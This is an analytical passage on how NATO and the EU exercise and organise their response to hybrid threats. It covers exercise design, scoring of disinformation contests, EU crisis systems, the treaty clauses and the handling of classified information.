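A third officer, usually from a training centre such as the Joint Warfare Centre, may direct the exercise. The centre supplies the scenario, the event list and the opposing force, and changes them during play if the exercise drifts from its objectives. An opposing force in a NATO exercise therefore has limited freedom. It may surprise the players, but it may not win before they have used the procedures they came to practise.

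The manual also limits late additions to the scenario. Planners should accept few new training requirements in stage 2 and, in stage 3, refuse any that put the exercise at risk. This rule is useful for hybrid scenarios because every agency that joins wants its own event, and adding one for each soon makes the crisis hard to believe.

The staff being tested, known as the training audience, draft their own training objectives, and the officer conducting the exercise approves them. Each objective describes a performance, the conditions and a standard. Staff know their own weaknesses, but they may also prefer objectives they expect to meet.

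The manual has limited authority over CMX. It covers military training and applies to the headquarters and units of NATO's two strategic commands. One paragraph requires all NATO exercises to use the manual's method from 2025, but commanders cannot set objectives for the ambassadors and ministries that play in CMX. The two commands also play, and they probably use the method to prepare their own part. CMX planners follow at least some of the same steps, since the November 2025 meeting in Budapest was an "initial planning conference", the manual's name for the first of its three main planning meetings. The manual is good evidence of how NATO staff think about exercise design, but it does not show what a CMX scenario contains.

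### Scripted events and live opponents

With an event list, planners can make sure that each procedure is used, give two teams identical events to compare their results, and write storylines that require cooperation. In the storylines of NATO's Cyber Coalition exercise, no country can "win the war" without talking to others, according to an organiser quoted by The Record. Each country holds only part of the evidence, and the players have to decide whether they face an accident, a crime or a hostile state's campaign.

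A scripted enemy does not react to the players. If a ministry's press office exposed a forged fuel memo within an hour, a real adversary would drop the story or invent a better one. In a scripted exercise, the next scheduled event may still have drivers queuing for petrol, which teaches the press office that its quick response made no difference.

A live opposing team solves this problem. The best-known NATO example is Locked Shields, which the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn has organised since 2010. National teams, most of them working from their own countries, defend thousands of computer systems against attacks in real time. The 2026 edition added an election system, according to CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn*. Live opponents are expensive because they must be skilled and keep pace with the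 players. They also make comparison harder, since two defending teams may face quite different attacks.

NATO is trying to use AI to reduce the work of simulating an opponent who reacts to the players. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *AI in Audacious Training* (2026) describes software that drafts a storyline and a first set of injects for planners to edit. During play, a second tool proposes how the enemy might respond to the players' latest actions. In the exercise LOYAL LEDA 2026, a small team gave an AI agent the exercise's reference documents and used it to help generate events for an unscripted phase, which NATO calls "dynamic play".

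The command has not published results. Most of the measures it is considering concern speed and workload, such as the time needed to build an event list and how quickly the opposing side can respond. Experts will also review whether the opposing side's actions are credible. Their review matters more, because an AI agent that works from NATO's own exercise documents may save time but still produce an opponent that behaves as NATO's planners already expect.

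### Karti against Perantsa

In 2026 a NATO team faced live opponents in a contest about disinformation at the NATO–Ukraine Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre (JATEC) in Bydgoszcz, Poland. JATEC opened in 2025, and Ukraine provides a third of its 60 staff. JATEC's *About the Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre* lists developing opposing forces for NATO exercises among its activities.

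The Financial Times' *Nato narrowly beats Russia-style enemy in cyber attack simulation* is the main account of an exercise in which Ukrainian officials played Karti, an authoritarian state with an old claim to the territory of its neighbour, Perantsa. Their opponents played Perantsa's authorities. Over three days the teams worked through a blackout that followed a cyber attack on the power grid, a major flood, and hackers' hijacking of the banking system. The report appeared on 7 June 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainians playing Russia came close to beating NATO in cyber war exercise* (2026).

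In the Financial Times' account, the attacks and the flood were the setting for a contest over public messaging, and nobody hacked or defended a power grid. The Karti team filled simulated social media with AI-generated posts that blamed each crisis on incompetence and corruption, and offered Karti's help to the victims. Perantsa's team appealed for national unity and warned people against looting.

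Ukrinform's *NATO – Ukraine JATEC to hold training on countering Russian PsyOps* announced a JATEC seminar built around a digital game called Cohesion. A Red and a Blue team compete to influence a neutral Green audience, and are then scored to decide which did so more effectively. The announcement probably describes the contest later held in Bydgoszcz, because the organiser, timing and format match, although neither account mentions the other.

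A panel that included academics and disinformation specialists kept score. The Financial Times reported that Karti lost "only narrowly" in two of the scenarios, but it did not give the points or say what happened in the third. *AI Is Outpacing NATO's Hybrid Defense Playbook* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, took this to mean that NATO won two of the three scenarios, which is plausible. The brief also credited NATO's teams with successfully defending infrastructure, but the newspaper's account does not support that claim.

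Yvonne Rötter, a lieutenant colonel at the German armed forces' Centre for Digitalisation, thought the Ukrainians were faster, more creative and better at using AI. She suggested they may have lost the contest because they did not keep to a consistent story with a few core messages. A Ukrainian participant objected that Russia's core messages change every day.

If the judges did reward consistency, they applied a standard that suits a government trying to earn trust. An attacker who wants people to stop believing anyone has less need for a consistent story, and many contradictory claims may work well for that aim. The judges might then have marked Karti down for its most realistic behaviour. Organisers can avoid this by deciding before play what each side is trying to achieve and how to recognise success.

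The contest also cannot show how much AI helped. The Ukrainians had long experience of Russian methods as well as better AI skills, and nobody reported a second Karti team working without AI for comparison. People who assess AI models for dangerous abilities need that comparison because they mainly want to know what the model adds to what a skilled person can already do.

Some months later, NATO's strategic communications centre (NATO StratCom COE) tried another way of scoring teams. Teams from 13 countries took part in SYNESIS 2026, an exercise in Latvia in October, in which an AI-simulated society reacted to their actions. The centre wanted to show how the teams' efforts correlated with effects on the simulated audiences. Sārts told Latvian Television that teams could see in real time whether they were keeping the public's confidence or losing it to the other side, the Daily Baltic reported.

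A simulated public reacts immediately and applies the same rules to every team, which a panel of judges may not do. But its reactions depend on its designers' assumptions about how people behave. If official statements calm the simulated public more easily than they would calm real people, teams will learn to rely on them. The centre would need to test the simulation against how real populations behaved in past crises before treating its scores as evidence that a message works.

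### A tabletop about jamming

In February 2026 the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, and StrategEast, a non-profit that promotes the digital economy in Eurasia, held a tabletop exercise for senior US and Ukrainian experts. Jason Israel, Anatoly Motkin and Hanna Myshko described the exercise for CEPA in an article that Res Publica republished as *Blurred Borders*.

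The scenario begins at Šiauliai airport in Lithuania. A delegation is about to board a flight when it hears that signals and communications are failing across Ukraine, apparently because Russia has stepped up its jamming. Two groups worked separately on a response.

One group treated the incident as a public safety crisis that NATO had to calm quickly. It proposed consultations under Article 4 of NATO's treaty, which any ally can request when it feels threatened, along with a coordinated investigation and some diplomatic and economic pressure. The other group saw it as another episode in a long Russian campaign. It asked whether Russia was deliberately widening the conflict, and put more weight on keeping NATO and the EU united and on helping Ukrainian forces operate without reliable communications.

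The organisers then moved the scenario forward a month, when a similar disruption had contributed to an airliner disaster that killed civilians from several NATO countries. Even then, most participants thought that vagueness, precedent and political risk would probably prevent the allies from invoking Article 5, NATO's commitment to collective defence. They looked instead for responses short of open conflict, such as publishing selected intelligence or helping Ukraine to target the jammers.

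Both groups worked from the same reports, so their disagreement came from how they interpreted the event rather than from what they knew. The jump in time then made the harm more severe without clarifying whether Russia had meant to cause deaths, so the organisers could see whether severity alone would change people's minds.

The conclusions need more caution. Israel, Motkin and Myshko argued that NATO should integrate Ukraine's defence innovation much more deeply, and StrategEast works to build technology partnerships between Ukraine and the United States. The participants came from only two countries, one of them outside NATO, and their prediction about Article 5 is an informed opinion about how all 32 NATO governments would behave.

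### Criticism of the scenarios

The sharpest criticism comes from Informationsstelle Militarisierung (2018), a German anti-militarist research group, which objected that PACE17 and its successor both treated social movements as tools of hostile states. The Council of the EU's instructions for PACE17 describe the AGG as organising "riots disguised as demonstrations" and record its complaint that EU countries have increased their military presence in the Mediterranean.

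In 2018 the planners replaced the AGG with an "Anti-Western Group", which also had foreign funding and connections to NGOs. In the scenario, the group demonstrated in Brussels with slogans such as "NO MORE COLONISATION" and "SELF-DETERMINATION NOW!". Informationsstelle Militarisierung feared that officials who practised on such material would come to see peace movements as hybrid threats and might use methods meant for countering false news against dissenting opinions.

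Part of this charge is convincing. The AGG's complaint about the Mediterranean is at least arguable within the story, where the EU has been running a naval operation for two years. Players encounter this criticism of the EU only as the propaganda of a violent group, and PACE17's published list of actors includes no peaceful movement making the same point. An official could therefore finish the exercise without having to distinguish a foreign operation from a sincere protest.

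The research group also argued that the EU was preparing to solve civilian problems, including migration and disinformation, by military means. The evidence for this is weaker, because PACE17's storylines mainly trigger civilian systems for sharing information and coordinating decisions, and the instructions do not ask players to act against demonstrators. Hostile states do sometimes fund or impersonate protest groups, so a scenario that left this out would be less realistic.

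Neither the EU nor NATO appears to have replied publicly to the criticism. On 31 August 2018, more than three months before the research group's article, the German government answered parliamentary questions about that year's exercise. The group used that answer to describe the exercise's purpose and Germany's part in it, but cited no official defence of the fictional protesters.

A more general complaint is that exercises are too calm. Alexandru Fotescu, who studies cognitive warfare at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg, told the Financial Times that JATEC's game could improve cooperation between agencies but could not reproduce wartime conditions, in which people are emotional and feel that their existence is at stake. A longer event list would not fix this, because players know the crisis isn't real even when planners tire them with long hours and contradictory reports.

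The problem with the protesters would be easier to fix. Planners could include a genuine protest movement with a reasonable grievance in the next scenario, and have the hostile state promote the movement's posts without the protesters' knowledge. Officials would then have to expose the foreign accounts while leaving the protesters free to make their case, and the directing staff could record whether the officials managed both.

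## Recognising a campaign and starting the response

Exercise planners decide in advance which incidents are part of the campaign. In a real crisis, officials have to work that out themselves, then persuade others to act even though some of the incidents may turn out to be accidents.

In October 2025, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told the European Parliament that Europe faced a deliberate campaign, before anyone had established who was behind each part of it. Two incidents were a coincidence, she said, but "three, five, 10" were a campaign. According to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *EU must respond to Russia's hybrid warfare campaign, says von der Leyen*, she was referring to air incursions, cyber attacks and damaged undersea cables. Some of the drones seen over European countries were still unidentified, and To Vima's *Von der Leyen urges EU to counter hybrid warfare threats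 from Russia* noted that she did not explicitly blame Russia for every incident.

A cluster of incidents is weaker evidence of a campaign than it seems. Suppose, using invented rates, that a country has a one in ten chance of each of three incidents in any ten-day period: a serious ransomware attack, damage to a cable, and a harmful forgery. If the three are unrelated, all of them will occur in that country in only one in a thousand such periods on average. But the EU has 27 members and a year has about 36 ten-day periods, which makes nearly 1,000 opportunities a year. An office that watches the whole EU should therefore expect about one such coincidence a year even without any coordination.

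Details that connect the incidents are better evidence. In the example of the port, the cut cable and the forged memo about a fuel shortage, specialists might find that someone wrote the memo the day before the anchor hit the cable. That would be hard to explain as coincidence. But noticing it requires both the file's history and the time of the break, which are held by two different offices.

### The Hybrid Fusion Cell

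The EU created the Hybrid Fusion Cell in 2016 to bring such details together. It is a group of analysts in the EU Intelligence and Situation Centre (INTCEN), which is part of the EEAS. According to the *EU operational protocol for countering hybrid threats 'EU Playbook'* (2016), issued jointly by the European Commission and the High Representative, the cell receives classified and public information from the EEAS, the Commission, EU agencies and member states. It works on cyber threats with CERT-EU, the computer emergency team that protects the EU's institutions.

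The cell depends heavily on what national services choose to send. According to the Council of the EU's instructions for PACE17, INTCEN and its military counterpart combine finished intelligence reports from member states with information from the EU institutions. Analysts can also request information, but they have to suspect something before they know what to ask.

The cyber agency in the port example believes it is dealing with an ordinary criminal gang, so it has no obvious reason to tell a cell that studies hybrid threats. The coastguard has even less reason to report a careless captain. The cell may therefore receive mainly incidents that somebody already finds suspicious, although its purpose is to find connections nobody has suspected. The European Commission's *EU Protocol for countering hybrid threats* (2023) confirms that even the cell's annual analysis of hybrid trends relies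 on voluntary contributions.

Governments could reduce the problem by reporting certain kinds of incident whatever the apparent cause, although analysts would then have to read many more reports of real accidents. Teams assessing an AI model face a similar choice. If the specialists in cyber attacks and influence operations share only their most alarming findings, nobody will notice two moderate abilities that are dangerous together.

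### From a warning to a decision

The 2016 Playbook set out how a warning would pass from the cell to the EU's leaders. If the cell identified a possible hybrid threat, the director of INTCEN would alert the "operational" level, made up of the top officials of the European Commission and the EEAS and the chair of the committee of member states' ambassadors. This group would then prepare recommendations for the political level, and could suggest starting one or more of the EU's crisis systems in a light, monitoring form. The Commission wanted officials to be able to do this before a full crisis developed.

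PACE17 was meant to test this route. One of its objectives was to use the Fusion Cell to trigger an EU response.

The Commission and the High Representative replaced the Playbook in April 2023. They said the revision took account of lessons from PACE, but did not say which lesson led to which change.

| | 2016 Playbook | 2023 protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the levels, from top to bottom | Political-strategic, operational, technical | Political, strategic, operational |
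| Fusion Cell | Its warning leads to recommendations on which crisis systems to start | Supplies assessments, and is one of the EEAS's contact points |
| Contact points in the Council's secretariat | The IPCR team | The IPCR team for a crisis, and the staff of a working party on hybrid threats for a detected campaign |
| Information manipulation | Mentioned briefly | Covered by an alert system, a dedicated toolbox and a chapter on public communication |
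| Real cases | None | Five, including Belarus in 2021 and Ukraine in 2022 |
| Circulation | Restricted (LIMITE) | Unrestricted |

The new names for the levels could confuse people. In 2016 "operational" meant the secretaries-general, but it now means duty centres, analysts and specialist departments. An official who learned the old meaning and asks for the operational level may reach a duty officer instead of someone who can recommend a decision.

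More importantly, the revised text no longer spells out the steps from the cell's warning to a recommendation. It lists whom to contact at each level, and leaves the steps towards a coordinated response to separate guidelines from December 2022. The 2023 protocol covers the EU's tools more fully than the 2016 Playbook did, but is less clear about what to do with an early warning.

The two contact points in the Council's secretariat may also cause hesitation. Officials are supposed to contact one team about a crisis and another about a detected campaign, but an official with three ambiguous reports may not yet know whether they are dealing with either.

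### The EU's three crisis systems

The EEAS's crisis response mechanism deals with emergencies that occur outside the EU or have an external dimension, especially when EU staff are in danger or EU citizens abroad need help. ARGUS, created in 2005, connects the Commission's departments. IPCR, set up by the Council in 2013, brings in the member states. The government holding the Council's six-month rotating presidency leads IPCR under the authority of the ambassadors' committee, as the Council of the EU's *IPCR working methods under the Swedish Presidency* (2023) explains.

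ARGUS has two phases and IPCR has three modes, so officials can start with shared information and move to political coordination later:

| System | Who starts it | What it produces | Connection to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEAS crisis response mechanism | The EEAS, although neither version of the protocol names the official | Crisis meetings, and round-the-clock monitoring if necessary | Senior managers from the Commission and the Council's secretariat can join the meetings |
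| ARGUS phase I | The Commission department most affected | Information shared between departments | The EEAS and EU agencies have access to the alert system |
| ARGUS phase II | The Commission's president | Meetings of a Crisis Coordination Committee | All the relevant EU services take part |
| IPCR monitoring | The presidency, in recent cases | A web page for sharing reports | The Commission, the EEAS and member states can all contribute |
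| IPCR information-sharing | The presidency, or the Council's secretariat, the Commission and the EEAS in agreement with it | Joint analytical reports | The Commission and the EEAS must write the reports |
| IPCR full activation | The presidency, or a member state that invokes the solidarity clause | Roundtables that prepare proposals for EU action | Ministers or national leaders decide on the proposals |

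The analytical reports are the main link between the systems. According to a booklet from the Council of the EU, nobody has to write one in monitoring mode, so each government can upload its own account without anyone combining them. From information-sharing mode upwards, the Commission and the EEAS have to produce a common picture for all member states. This is a large step in a hybrid crisis because it makes them responsible for examining the incidents together.

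The Commission's Emergency Response Coordination Centre (ERCC), which works around the clock, also connects the systems. It helps to run ARGUS phase I and is the central contact point for IPCR. It is best known for coordinating emergency help, such as generators or medical teams, that countries offer through the EU's Civil Protection Mechanism.

### What officials did in 2021, 2022 and 2024

In 2021 Belarus directed migrants towards its borders with the EU, in what the European Commission calls a hybrid attack. The Commission immediately started ARGUS phase I and a specialised network for migration crises. Lithuania requested help through the Civil Protection Mechanism, and 20 countries offered tents, beds, heaters, generators and food. The presidency called an extraordinary meeting of interior ministers and held expert-level IPCR roundtables.

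Using the IPCR was probably easier than it would be in most hybrid crises. The Council of the EU's *The integrated political crisis response (IPCR)* records that the system has been in full mode for migration since November 2015, so the presidency presumably did not have to argue for a new activation. Similarly, in 2026 the Cypriot presidency called an emergency meeting on Iran under an activation that dated from the start of the war in Gaza, as reported in Cyprus News Agency's *Emergency activation of EU's IPCR mechanism for Iran following Cyprus Presidency request*. The response to a campaign unlike any current crisis could not rely on an existing activation in this way.

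The systems started at different times in the months around Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. After cyber attacks on Ukrainian government websites, the Commission used ARGUS phase I to share daily information about cyber activity and information manipulation, so one channel carried two subjects that different specialists usually handle. Von der Leyen moved ARGUS to phase II on 22 February 2022. Russia invaded on 24 February, and the Council activated IPCR in full on 27 February.

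The Commission's high-level coordination therefore began two days before the invasion, and the Council's began three days after it. The gap shows that the same build-up can be enough to start one system and not another. It does not mean that member states were uninformed, because the Fusion Cell was also briefing two Council working parties, one on hybrid threats and one on cyber issues.

The Council took a different approach before the European elections of June 2024. On 17 and 18 April, EU leaders asked the institutions and national authorities to cooperate against disinformation and foreign interference. The Belgian presidency put IPCR into information-sharing mode on 24 April. This is the only IPCR activation on the Council's public list that concerned foreign interference itself.

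The date of the elections, rather than a particular attack, determined when the activation began. This is a sensible way to avoid the problem of recognition, because governments could start comparing reports before anyone had proved that a campaign existed. In the port example, where the ransomware strikes ten days before an election, a similar arrangement would already be running when the first email arrived. The approach works only for attacks on events that officials can anticipate.

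### Integrated Resolve 2024

IR24, which involved 24 member states, the United States and Norway, let officials use these systems together. In the first phase, players planned an EU military operation and coordinated help for citizens caught in a crisis abroad. In the second, they faced hybrid scenarios at several levels, including the evacuation of EU citizens from a conflict zone. The member states' ambassadors held a debate, the Council activated IPCR, and the Commission used its crisis instruments, including the ERCC, according to an agency report in ThePrint.

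The scenario included tasks for each system. A consular emergency is a typical task for the EEAS's mechanism, and requests for equipment or rescue teams go to the ERCC. The Hungarian Ministry of Defence wrote that players used IPCR tools to respond to the second phase, and mentioned the Civil Protection Mechanism in particular. Hungary held the Council presidency at the time, so its officials were presumably leading IPCR while others in Budapest played an affected government.

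The agency report called the exercise a success that had significantly strengthened the EU's ability to respond. That is the organisers' view, and no published measurement supports it. The public accounts do not mention who first connected the incidents, whether the Fusion Cell gave a warning, or how long the ambassadors took to reach agreement.

The activation of IPCR is also weak evidence that officials would recognise a real campaign, because the planners probably wrote events serious enough to require it. It would be more informative to know how many hours passed between the first event and the first warning that the events were connected, and how many passed between that warning and the activation. The directing staff could have collected both figures from its message logs if it kept the same kind of records as in PACE17.

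### Consultation and response measures in NATO

NATO's process starts with consultation under Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which takes place whenever an ally believes that its territorial integrity, political independence or security is under threat. The ally does not have to prove that an attack took place or name a culprit, and the others cannot block the request by disputing the evidence. Poland used the article in September 2025 after Russian drones entered its airspace, and Estonia did so later that month after an incursion by Russian fighter jets.

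NATO's committees and military authorities then assess the situation and propose options to the North Atlantic Council. Many of the options come from a prepared list of crisis response measures, which cover fields such as military readiness, the protection of forces, civil preparedness and public information. The detailed list is classified. Preparing measures in advance saves time, because ambassadors can discuss a text that their governments' lawyers and military staffs have already examined. Once the Council approves a measure, the allies carry out much of the work through their own forces and ministries. (NATO abbreviates crisis response measure as CRM, which is also the EU's abbreviation for the EEAS's crisis response mechanism.)

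In the port example, the Council might approve closer surveillance of the sea around other power cables. This would be useful whether the ship's captain was a saboteur or careless, so allies who disagreed about the cause could still support it.

Article 5 sets a much higher bar. It treats an armed attack on one ally as an attack on all, and each ally must then take the action it considers necessary, which may include armed force. NATO has said since 2014 that a cyber attack could lead allies to invoke Article 5, and since 2016 that a hybrid attack could. It has deliberately not published a threshold, because an attacker who knew the threshold could stay just below it.

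The allies faced uncertain attribution when they invoked Article 5 after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The following day the Council agreed that the article would apply if the attacks proved to have been directed from abroad. It confirmed this on 2 October, after American officials presented their evidence. A conditional decision like this lets allies show unity at once without claiming to know more than they do. Confirmation took nearly three weeks, however, even though nobody doubted that there had been an attack.

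### The treaty clauses side by side

The EU has its own mutual assistance clause, Article 42.7 of the Treaty on European Union, and a solidarity clause, Article 222 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

| Clause | Situation | How it starts | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO Article 4 | An ally considers itself under threat | Any ally asks | Consultation, with no duty to act |
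| NATO Article 5 | An armed attack on an ally | The allies agree that the article applies | Each ally takes the action it considers necessary |
| EU Article 42.7 | Armed aggression on a member state's territory | The victim asks the other members for help | The others owe aid "by all the means in their power" |
| EU Article 222 | A terrorist attack, or a natural or man-made disaster | The affected state invokes it | The EU and its members act jointly, and IPCR starts automatically |

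Article 42.7 is worded more strongly than Article 5, but the EU has no military command structure comparable to NATO's to carry it out. France invoked the clause after the terrorist attacks in Paris in November 2015, then arranged the help it wanted with each government separately. The clause does not override the policies of neutral members or the commitments of those in NATO.

Article 222, the solidarity clause, looks more suitable for a hybrid crisis because a state can ask for help with a disaster before anyone knows who caused it. But under the EU's rules for applying the clause, the crisis must clearly overwhelm the state's own capacity. A competent attacker can stay below that threshold by causing several moderate problems instead of one catastrophe. The Council attributes every IPCR activation on its public list to a decision by the presidency, not to the solidarity clause.

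The three incidents in the port example would probably not qualify for Article 5, Article 42.7 or Article 222. The country could invoke Article 4 if it belonged to NATO.

### CMX25

Governments rehearsed this process in NATO's most recent Crisis Management Exercise, from 13 to 18 March 2025. The Hungarian Ministry of Defence's *Coordinated National and Alliance Cooperation at the NATO Crisis Management Exercise* (2025) confirms that the North Atlantic Council decided on proposals from its committees. The scenario remains secret, so outsiders do not know whether any player invoked Article 4 or Article 5, or which response measures the Council approved. NATO also planned staff exchanges with the EEAS, the Commission and the Council of the EU.

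Hungary and Lithuania organised their parts of the exercise differently. The Hungarian government authorised the defence ministry to coordinate Hungary's part. The ministry's permanent state secretary, Árpád Vidoven, directed the work of Hungary's mission to NATO, the other ministries, the armed forces, law enforcement and the national security services. Players in Brussels and Budapest had to reconcile Hungary's interests with its commitments to NATO.

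Vidoven had also been Hungary's national director for IR24 five months earlier, so one senior official saw how the Hungarian government worked with both organisations, although in two separate crises. Other governments could copy this arrangement, which carries experience between the two series with little extra effort.

In Lithuania, the National Crisis Management Centre coordinated the exercise. The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence listed 13 participating bodies, including the health, energy and transport ministries, two intelligence services, the police, the border guard and a centre for health emergencies. The list includes no separate agency for cyber security or disinformation, though some of the bodies may handle both.

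The Lithuanian arrangement has an advantage in a hybrid campaign because the first incidents may affect a hospital or a power company, and a health official may find it more natural to call a crisis centre than the defence ministry. The Hungarian arrangement may work better once the crisis turns military. Neither ministry published results that would allow a comparison.

### Where the response can stall

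Governments can send generators, warn other ports, guard cables and correct a forged memo before they know who is responsible for an attack, but they need to identify the attacker before they impose sanctions, make public accusations or invoke collective defence. A crisis team that treats attribution as the first task may delay help that nobody objects to, so it makes sense to put the two kinds of response on separate timetables.

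Attribution can still take longer than the campaign. EUISS's *Can Europe's new Emergency Security Protocol deliver a credible response* (2026) cites two cases from November 2026 in which national authorities blamed Russian intelligence. Denmark said it had thwarted an assassination plot, and Estonia attributed an attempted arson attack on a drone manufacturer to Russia's military intelligence service. After such an accusation, other governments have to decide whether to accept evidence they may not be allowed to see in full.

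The need for consensus tends to cause delay after consultations have begun. One ally can start consultations in NATO, and the Council presidency can activate IPCR without a vote. But the North Atlantic Council needs the agreement of all 32 allies to approve a response, and EU sanctions normally need the agreement of all 27 member states. Talks can therefore begin quickly and end without an agreed response, and evaluators who record only when the meeting took place would count that as a success.

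The events of February 2022 show that the EU responds through several systems, but it is harder to establish whether having several slows the EU down. Separate systems allow one institution to start early while another is still unconvinced, as happened before the invasion of Ukraine. They can also leave officials answering similar questions for different meetings. In its guidelines of December 2022, the Council of the EU acknowledged that the various sets of measures against hybrid campaigns need close interaction, but it relied on existing procedures to achieve this.

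It can also be unclear who leads. The most affected department starts and leads ARGUS phase I, and the most relevant service leads the analytical reports for IPCR. Officials call this principle the "centre of gravity". It works well for an earthquake or an epidemic, but the port example involves transport, energy, cyber security and disinformation about equally, and an attacker could choose targets so that no department is the obvious leader. The Commission's president can settle the matter inside the Commission by starting phase II, but she has no authority over the Council or NATO.

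The EU's rotating presidency adds a complication, because the government responsible for leading IPCR may have no seat in the North Atlantic Council. This was the case throughout 2026, when Cyprus and Ireland, both outside NATO, held the presidency.

In September 2026, von der Leyen proposed an Emergency Security Protocol that would deal with part of this. Any member state facing a serious security threat could call the others to fast consultations, a right similar to the one NATO allies have under Article 4. At present, a single government can force an IPCR activation only by invoking the solidarity clause, which has a much higher threshold.

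Euronews' *EU hybrid response must work ‘hand in hand’ with NATO, ministers say* (2026) reports that EU foreign and defence ministers supported further work on the proposed emergency security protocol but insisted that it complement NATO. The High Representative, Kaja Kallas, said it was too early to explain how the protocol would work, according to Anadolu Agency's *AB Yüksek Temsilcisi Kallas, acil güvenlik protokolünün NATO'yla uyumlu olması gerektiğini söyledi* (2026).

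In the EUISS commentary, Sijbren de Jong argues that the EU already has enough instruments but needs to combine them better. He thinks urgent consultations will help only if governments connect them to advance planning, a shared assessment of the wider campaign and a graduated set of responses. He also asks who would prepare the options and who would decide on them. This is one analyst's judgement, not a finding from an exercise, but it fits the events of 2022, when the EU had many systems but started them on different days.

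The next Integrated Resolve exercise could test the proposal before it is needed in a real crisis. The directing staff would give one government a few ambiguous reports and let it decide whether to call the other 26 together. One of the reports would describe a genuine accident, so that calling them too early could also be a mistake.

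## Sharing information across agencies and classification levels

Governments that meet in an emergency can discuss only evidence they are allowed to share with one another. Suppose, in the port example, NATO learns from a secret source that the ransomware gang takes orders from a foreign government. The coastguard and the ministry's press office need to know, but their staff rarely handle secret documents, and NATO may not be allowed to tell every EU member state.

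PACE17 is the best public example of how officials try to work around this problem. The Council of the EU's instructions to players had about four times as many pages on handling information as on the storyline.

### How secrecy shaped PACE17

The EU mostly uses three classification levels. Disclosing a "restricted" document early might cause harm, disclosing a "confidential" one could cause great harm, and disclosing a "secret" one could cause severe damage to the EU or a member state. The LIMITE marking on the instructions is not a classification level.

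NATO's scenario, including its invented news reports, was secret, so EU players were to respond only to the EU's separate, unclassified storyline until the joint phase began on 4 October.

From then on, every document and email was classified and could go only to the institutions. An EU official who could write to national capitals on 3 October about the trouble at the oil shipping companies could no longer do so two days later. This caused no difficulty in the exercise because the directing staff was by then simulating the capitals. In a real crisis, member states might be unable to follow the EU's work just as its staff began exchanging information with NATO.

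Security requirements also limited who could take part in the joint phase. Staff needed clearances and could meet only in secured rooms, and each institution had to find its own secure workspace. Vetting can take months, so a department whose best disinformation analyst had no clearance would have had to send someone else. Yet the planners expected most messages to be classified no higher than restricted, and officials can read restricted documents without a clearance after a security briefing. Everyone therefore probably worked under these conditions because of a small amount of secret material.

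Planners of a joint AI assessment could avoid this by keeping the most sensitive details, such as working attack code, out of the shared storyline from the start.

### One report's route from NATO to the Commission

Imagine that NATO's analysts conclude in a secret report that the same group hacked an AIFOS warship and a tanker company. A Commission official who works on oil supplies needs to read it. The report is invented, but its route follows the Council of the EU's instructions:

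1. NATO sends the report over its own secure network to a terminal in Brussels. The EU Military Staff's duty officers had such terminals, and so did NATO's liaison team there.
2. Someone transfers the report by hand to SOLAN, the EEAS's classified network. The two networks have an "air gap" between them, which means that they have no electronic connection.
3. The EEAS registers the report, as it must for anything confidential or above that enters or leaves an organisation.
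4. The EEAS sends the report to the Commission over another network, CIMS. This may require a second manual transfer.
5. The registry of the Commission's home affairs department records its arrival. The Commission used this registry for classified exchanges with the other institutions.
6. The official reads the report in a protected area, after showing a need to know its contents, holding the right clearance and receiving a security briefing.

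These steps exist for good reasons. An air gap makes it harder for malicious software to spread between networks, and registers help investigators trace a leak. But the report passes through several people before it reaches anyone who understands oil supplies, and it is delayed whenever one of them is busy or has gone home. CIMS reached only five Commission sites. The instructions list the Secretariat-General and the home affairs department as examples but not the energy department, so the official may have had to go to another building.

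Each system could carry information up to a fixed level:

| Highest level | System in 2017 | Whom it connected |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | BICES, for intelligence | NATO, two EU military operations, the EU Military Staff, INTCEN, the EEAS's secure communications staff and CERT-EU |
| Secret | NSWAN link | NATO and its terminals at the EU Military Staff |
| Secret | SOLAN | EEAS staff and the Council's central registry |
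| Secret | CIMS | EEAS headquarters, EU delegations abroad and five Commission sites |
| Confidential | CORTESY | The EEAS, the Commission, the Council's secretariat, 28 foreign ministries and most national missions in Brussels |
| Restricted | RUE | The Commission and the EEAS |
| Restricted | ACID, which encrypts files for the internet | Agencies, missions and others without RUE |
| Unclassified, including LIMITE | Ordinary office computers | All players |

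A classified document can move to another system only if security authorities have accredited the receiving system for at least the document's level. The secret report could therefore go from NATO's terminal to SOLAN but not to CORTESY or RUE. A restricted document could also move up to SOLAN.

Information moves more easily to higher classification levels than to lower ones. An analyst who combines a public rumour with a secret report has to keep the result on a secret system, where people who study such rumours may be unable to read it. To share the conclusion more widely, someone has to write a version without the secret details and get permission to release it.

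None of the listed systems could carry a secret document to a national foreign ministry. Even without political obstacles, the EU would have needed a courier or some other arrangement to show the hacking report to 28 governments.

Specialists also had unequal access to intelligence. CERT-EU's cyber specialists and INTCEN's intelligence analysts could use BICES to exchange intelligence with NATO, but the EEAS's strategic communications team, which works on disinformation, is not among the listed users. That team apparently relied on colleagues to notice what it needed and pass it on. An AI assessment would have the same weakness if only the cyber attack specialists could see a model's full test results.

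If a sender put the same classified information on two systems, the Council of the EU required a note saying so, to help recipients identify duplicates. Without the note, an analyst might count one report as two independent sources and become too confident that a campaign was under way.

### Requests for information

Before sending a request for information, a player had to work out which body would hold the answer. The request form also had a space for the classification level of the reply. This is useful because a secret answer is no help to someone who can receive only restricted documents. For example, an official could ask for a reply that she could pass on to the tanker company. The source might then be able to confirm that the company was under attack without revealing how it knew.

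When the directing staff answered for a body outside the exercise, the storyline could continue. But a simulated intelligence service, like a simulated government, is easier to deal with than a real one, because it has no informants to protect or lawyers to consult. A real service might refuse to answer, or send a reply that an official could read but not share.

The directing staff can also simulate this reluctance by delaying some answers, refusing others, and releasing a few on condition that the official does not show them to anyone else. The instructions for PACE17 do not say whether the staff planned to do this.

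### Communications tests and traffic logs

The organisers planned two communications tests before the exercise. In the first week of September, they would check the directing staff's equipment and the connections between EU buildings in Brussels. A week before play began, they would test the links to players elsewhere and confirm who was at the other end. Routine test messages would then continue until the exercise started.

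NATO planned to begin sending classified events to EU players on 1 September, so the EU may have been checking its own connections as the first events arrived.

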